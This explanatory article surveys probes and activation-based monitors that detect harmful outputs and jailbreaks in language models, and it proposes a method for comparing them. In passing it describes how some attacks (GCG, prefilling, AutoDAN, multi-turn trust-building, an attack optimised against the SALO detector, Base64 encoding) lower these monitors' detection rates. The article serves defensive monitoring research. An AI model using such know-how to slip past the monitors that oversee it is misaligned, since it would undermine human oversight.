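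score = hazard − α × support + β × drift

The hazard score estimates whether harmful content will begin soon. The support score estimates whether the response is still safe or calming, which should prevent alarms on emotional but appropriate replies. The drift score measures how far the hidden state has moved from the prompt's average state in a direction typical of unsafe replies. Because all three scores are weighted sums and the prompt's average is fixed, their total is a single projection of the current hidden state plus a constant for each prompt.

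The monitor then smooths the score:

smoothed score = 0.3 × new score + 0.7 × previous smoothed score

If the score jumps by 10 for one token, the smoothed score rises by only 3 and then fades. If the score stays 10 higher, the smoothed score rises by 8.3 after five tokens. Smoothing therefore reduces false alarms from brief spikes but delays warnings by a few tokens.

With Qwen3-8B, *AERIC* had an AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which safety depends on context, and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model that checks text as it appears, scored 0.683 and 0.822. The 95% intervals overlap on both sets. These AUROCs use the smoothed score at the end of the response, so they measure detection rather than early warning. *AERIC* increased response time by 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for the separate model.

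A second test measured how soon the alarm went off. On harmful requests from HarmBench, *AERIC* raised an alarm within 64 tokens in 64% of responses from Qwen and 47% from Gemma. On SocialHarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it did so in 68% for Qwen and 74% for Gemma. The threshold allowed alarms on at most 10% of safe responses in a separate calibration set.

These test sets contain only requests and don't mark where harm begins in the responses, so an alarm within 64 tokens may come after the harm has begun. A model may also have refused some of the requests, in which case the alarm stopped a safe reply. The hazard readout's training data do mark where harm begins, so a test like PREWARN on similar data could measure how many alarms come before that point.

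## How much is lost by keeping only one number?

All monitors end with one score, but they differ in how much information they keep until then. A refusal projection reduces each hidden state to one number before the monitor can compare tokens or layers. A richer monitor keeps more of the activations and learns how to combine them. Researchers can run both kinds of monitor on the same examples to estimate how much is lost by reducing early.

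### Refusal before the last token

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked for where in a prompt a model builds up its refusal. They used causal tracing, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the outcome. For example, they copied the hidden states for "How to make a bomb?" into a run on "How to make a cake?", three adjacent layers at a time. If the model then refused to answer the cake question, the copied states were enough to cause a refusal.

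Copying the states at "bomb" worked even in early layers, as expected, because those states encode the word itself. At the next token, the question mark, copying did almost nothing in early layers but had its strongest effect in the middle ones. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the last token of the prompt. In a larger test of 160 prompt pairs, copying the states just after the harmful word made Llama-3.2-3B refuse in over 60% of pairs at the best layers, compared with about 30% at the last token.

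Hu and colleagues call this pattern the Refusal Trajectory. It often persists when text added after the request suppresses refusal at the last token, since that text can't affect earlier tokens.

Hu and colleagues' detector, SALO, reads the raw hidden states of 11 middle layers at every token of the prompt. It slides small filters over these states, each covering three neighbouring layers and two to five neighbouring tokens, and computes a score from each filter's highest response. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts after removing those marked as jailbreaks.

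The baselines for SALO were a linear probe and projections onto a difference of means, computed either at the last token or from the average over all tokens. Every threshold allowed a 10% false-alarm rate on XSTest, a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the attacks, GCG appends an optimised string to the request, prefilling forces the reply to begin with agreement, and AutoDAN disguises the request in fluent text.

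| | Projection, last token | Projection, average | Linear probe | SALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 13.3% | 31.7% | 93.4% | 98.3% |
| GCG caught | 0.4% | 100% | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Prefilling caught | 16.9% | 100% | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| AutoDAN caught | 18.0% | 100% | 98.8% | 100% |
| AUROC on XSTest | 0.902 | 0.488 | 0.949 | 0.948 |

SALO did far better than the last-token projection, but so did the linear probe, which also produces one number from a weighted sum. Much of the projection's shortfall therefore came from its direction or threshold. The probe's detection rates were higher than SALO's on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Mistral-7B it detected only 32.0% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 98.8% for SALO.

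The averaged projection caught every jailbreak but ranked the XSTest questions no better than chance, so it was probably responding to the length or format of the jailbreaks rather than to harm. SALO does separate harmful from harmless questions on XSTest, but the length or format of the jailbreaks may also have raised its scores. Scoring harmless requests in the same jailbreak formats would test this.

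SALO benefits mainly from searching every position for a strong signal, and much less from following how activations change between neighbouring positions. When Hu and colleagues replaced the highest response with the average, AutoDAN detection fell from 100% to 0%. When they replaced SALO's filters with ones that examine one layer and one token at a time, GCG detection fell from 85.4% to 80.0%, and the other detection rates changed by at most two points. Doda's trajectory model also used earlier tokens to detect jailbreaks that a last-token probe missed.

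SALO needs access to hidden states and depends on the model recognising the harm. If the model can't decode a request written in Base64, for example, there may be no refusal signal to find. Hu and colleagues did not establish whether the same range of layers works in models with 70 billion or more parameters. Their causal tracing identifies states that are sufficient to cause a refusal but may not be necessary for one. An attack optimised against SALO for only 50 steps lowered its detection rate from 98.6% to 84.3% in a test with 70 prompts.

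### Movement across a conversation

A monitor can also keep a record of how far the hidden state moves between turns. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, studied attacks that build trust over several turns, steer towards a forbidden subject and then make the harmful request. Let v(t) be the hidden state at the end of the user's turn t, and let Δ(t) = v(t) − v(t−1). The monitor computes five numbers at each turn:

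- the size of the latest move, ‖Δ(t)‖
- the cosine between v(t) and v(t−1)
- the total path length so far, ‖Δ(2)‖ + … + ‖Δ(t)‖
- the change in the size of the move, ‖Δ(t)‖ − ‖Δ(t−1)‖
- the average size of the moves so far

If the hidden state moves 10 units away and then 10 back, its path length is 20, although it ends where it began. Kulkarni argues that each new phase of an attack moves the hidden state again, so attacks produce longer paths than harmless conversations.

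A classifier that used only the current turn's 5,376 activations in Gemma 3 27B caught 76.2% of attacks in a synthetic test set. Adding the five numbers raised this to 93.8%, with false alarms in 3.5% of harmless conversations. The five numbers alone caught 89.6%. On this test, the history helped even a monitor that already had the whole current hidden state.

On a mixture of real and synthetic conversations, monitors using only the five numbers caught 87% to 93% of attacks but flagged 57% to 74% of harmless conversations. Monitors that also used the activations caught 85% to 89% of attacks and flagged only 2% to 4% of harmless conversations. The five numbers show that a conversation has moved a lot, but many harmless conversations also move a lot, and the monitor needs the activations to distinguish them from attacks.

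Path length also tends to be higher for long conversations, because it can never decrease. A harmless 20-turn conversation with moves of length 10 would have a path length of 190, while an eight-turn attack with moves of length 20 would have a path length of 140. In real conversations, the monitors caught 53% to 58% of attacks with up to ten turns, but only 31% to 42% of attacks with more than 20 turns.

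Kulkarni labelled each synthetic turn as benign, pivoting or adversarial, and monitors trained on these labels had false-alarm rates of 0.5% to 2%. With a single label for the whole conversation, the rates rose to between 50% and 59%, probably because the harmless opening turns of attacks were then labelled as attacks.

The monitors also transferred poorly to new data and models. After training only on synthetic conversations, they flagged 99.1% of harmless real ones. Adding real conversations to the training data largely fixed the false alarms, but the monitors still caught only 47% to 71% of real attacks. When Kulkarni trained a classifier on the five numbers from one model and applied it to another, its F1 score averaged 50.4%, compared with 62.7% to 73.1% for classifiers tested on the model they were trained on.

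### Movement across layers

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, kept the whole direction of each move. For every token and layer, they computed the displacement

d(l) = h(l+1) − h(l)

and fed these vectors in order to an LSTM, a small network with a memory. They trained it to judge whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, then tested it on other sets of questions. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it averaged 79.3% on eight other datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe on the middle layer averaged 70.5%.

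Much of this lead comes from one dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the LSTM scored 96.9%. An LSTM trained on BoolQ itself reached only 85.1%, and Damirchi and colleagues don't explain why training on a different task worked better. Without BoolQ, the averages are 76.8% for the LSTM and 72.6% for the probe.

The order of the displacements mattered. A network that averaged them, ignoring their order, scored 73.2% on the eight datasets. Whether displacements worked better than hidden states depended on the training data. The same LSTM scored higher when it read the hidden states directly, at 83.6%, but when it was trained on OpenBookQA instead, it scored 76.8% with displacements and 69.9% with hidden states.

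Displacements also contain more information about position than they may seem to. Adding them up gives

h(L) = h(0) + d(0) + d(1) + … + d(L−1)

so an LSTM that reads every displacement can reconstruct everything except the token's initial vector h(0). Its success therefore doesn't show that movement matters and position does not.

A monitor that keeps only the size of each move loses most of this information. Damirchi and colleagues tried one-dimensional measures such as speed, acceleration and curvature. Speed worked best, but none was reliable across datasets and models.

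The toxicity tests are closer to safety monitoring. On ToxiGen, which contains implicit hate speech that keyword filters tend to miss, the LSTM on displacements scored 84.2% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 79.6% for the linear probe. With Qwen2.5-14B, both LSTMs beat the probe by about ten points, and the LSTM on hidden states did slightly better than the one on displacements.

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tests whether movement adds anything for a monitor that already uses position. It reduces the last prompt token's hidden state at each layer to a margin, a number that is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side. It computes three kinds of margin, one from distances to the two class averages, one from nearby training examples and one from a linear probe. It then summarises the margins across layers in 39 numbers that describe their level, changes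 between layers and overall shape.

The table gives averages over nine models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the last column, the training data excluded the benchmark used for testing.

| Monitor | AUROC | Caught at 3% false alarms | AUROC on a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, best single layer | 0.941 | 56.4% | 0.842 |
| Linear probes, all layers | 0.954 | 64.1% | 0.889 |
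| Difference of means, all layers | 0.911 | 46.6% | 0.889 |
| LSTM on displacements | 0.945 | 56.7% | 0.897 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 64.3% | 0.898 |

Using one number from every layer, instead of from just one, raised AUROC by only 0.013, but it increased the share of unsafe prompts caught at the strict threshold by about eight percentage points. Almost all of the gain came from the margin's level. Summaries of the level alone reached an AUROC of 0.954, and adding the changes between layers raised this to 0.955. The changes alone reached 0.900.

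Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rely more on movement in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They track how a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours rank among a fixed set of reference prompts at each layer. Jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. Their detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 across ten kinds of jailbreak on Llama2-7B, without any jailbreaks in its training data. However, a rank at each layer also records position, so this result doesn't show how much movement contributes on its own.

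Diffusion language models refine a whole text over many steps, so their activations form another kind of trajectory. In *D²-Monitor* (2026), probes that used all the steps did better on most models than probes that used only the final step.

### When less is better

A smaller readout has fewer weights to fit, which matters when labelled examples are scarce. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) compared two probes on Qwen2.5-7B, one with 3,584 weights that reads the last token at one layer and one with 100,352 weights that reads every layer and token. They trained both on up to a million labelled examples.

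At telling true statements from false ones on Qwen2.5-32B, the one-layer probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the larger probe was better with more. Curves fitted to smaller models predicted that with a million labels, the one-layer probe would reach an AUROC of 0.923 and the larger probe 0.935. The one-layer probe therefore lost little even with plentiful data, at least on new examples of the same kind. The crossing point varies by model and task, but a designer with a few hundred examples of a new failure has good reason to start with the one-layer probe.

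More flexible pooling doesn't always help either. In Guan and colleagues' comparison on complete responses, an attention probe that learned which tokens to emphasise had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.982 for a probe that took a plain average and 0.972 for one that used only the last token. While responses were still being generated, the attention probe caught 82.4% of harmful ones and raised false alarms on 4.7% of safe ones. A probe that pooled over a rolling window caught 91.3%, with false alarms on 1.7%.

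A single score is easy to threshold, but the threshold may not hold on new data. Guan and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on complete responses, but the actual rates were 19.0% with the averaging probe and 12.2% with the rolling one. The text monitor Qwen3Guard came closer, at 5.6%. All three monitors output one score, so the number of outputs can't explain the difference.

Simple directions can also hold up better on unfamiliar data. Sim and Park held out three difficult benchmarks in turn. At a 5% false alarm rate, a version of Geometry-Lite that used only distances to class averages caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 29.1% for the full version. The linear probes' margins separated the two classes much more strongly on the training data, but kept only 31% of that separation on the held-out benchmarks, while the margins from class averages kept 95% of theirs.

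Richer readouts did better on unfamiliar data in *Agent Safety From Within*. Combining features from several layers of Qwen3-4B raised the average macro-F1 from 80.7 to 86.2 on benchmarks represented in training, and from 62.6 to 65.7 on benchmarks left out of it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was larger on the left-out benchmarks than on the others, rising from 58.3 to 63.5.

Sometimes keeping two numbers takes almost no extra work. The Qwen3-4B probe's score is a sum over 2,560 entries. 23 of them account for half of the score difference between safe and unsafe tool use, and 16 account for half of the difference between harmless and harmful content. Each group contributes little to the other difference (11% and 1%). An operator could sum each group separately to get a rough idea of which risk raised the score, without retraining the probe.

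### A fair comparison

These studies use different models, targets and false-alarm rates, so their results can't be combined into a single figure for the loss. A team could measure the loss for its own monitor as follows:

1. Name the target, such as whether the model will start giving forbidden instructions within the next 50 tokens, and mark the onset in each failing response.
2. Record the hidden states and all four readouts at the same tokens. The logit margin comes from the last layer, so keep that layer's hidden states as well as those of the layer used for the other readouts.
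3. Train one predictor on delay vectors of each readout and another on the hidden states over the same tokens. Choose the settings for every predictor in the same way.
4. Give every predictor the model's confidence and the token position, and train one predictor on these controls alone.
5. Set each threshold to allow alarms on 5% of safe validation responses, counted over whole responses. On new responses, report the actual false-alarm rate and count only alarms that come before the onset.
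6. Hold out one kind of failure completely. The team must not use it to compute the refusal direction, train the probe, choose the words for the margin or pick a layer.

We invented the figures below to show how to read the results. Each figure is the share of failures that a predictor caught in time, assuming an actual false-alarm rate of 5% throughout.

| Inputs, including the controls | Known failures, one reading | Known failures, 16 readings | Held-out failure, 16 readings |
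|---|---|---|---|
| Controls alone | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Norm | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| Projection | 45% | 62% | 55% |
| Probe score | 60% | 70% | 36% |
| Logit margin | 35% | 48% | 37% |
| Whole hidden states | 75% | 80% | 38% |

On known failures, the predictor catches 40 points more than the controls when given 16 readings of the projection, and 58 points more when given the hidden states. The projection therefore provides about 69% of the gain from the hidden states. The remaining 18 points come from useful information in the hidden states that the predictor didn't get from the projection. The projection may have lost this information, but it's also possible that 16 readings are too few or the predictor is too simple. The team can test this by adding readings and trying a more flexible predictor until the results stop improving.

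The improvement from one reading to 16 could come from averaging out noise rather than from the order of the readings. To check, the team could shuffle the readings within each delay vector and retrain the predictor. If it does just as well, the order adds nothing that this predictor can use.

On the held-out failure, the projection catches 17 points more than the hidden states. The projection is computed from the hidden states, so it can't contain more information about the target, and the best possible predictor from hidden states must be at least as good. The hidden-state predictor in the table has probably learned features of the known failures that are absent from the new one, and more varied training data might help it.

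For the same reason, a small gap doesn't prove that a readout keeps everything relevant. Sixteen tokens at two layers give 131,072 numbers, and a predictor trained on a few hundred failures may use them badly. To check for this, the team can retrain both predictors on half of the examples. If going from half of the examples to all of them improves the hidden-state predictor much more than the scalar one, the gap would probably widen with more data.

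With 200 failures in the held-out group, each share near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about seven points, so the probe, the margin and the hidden states, at 36% to 38%, are too close to rank. The projection's lead is large enough to take seriously for this kind of failure, but the team would need to hold out other kinds in turn before relying on the projection to detect new kinds of failure.
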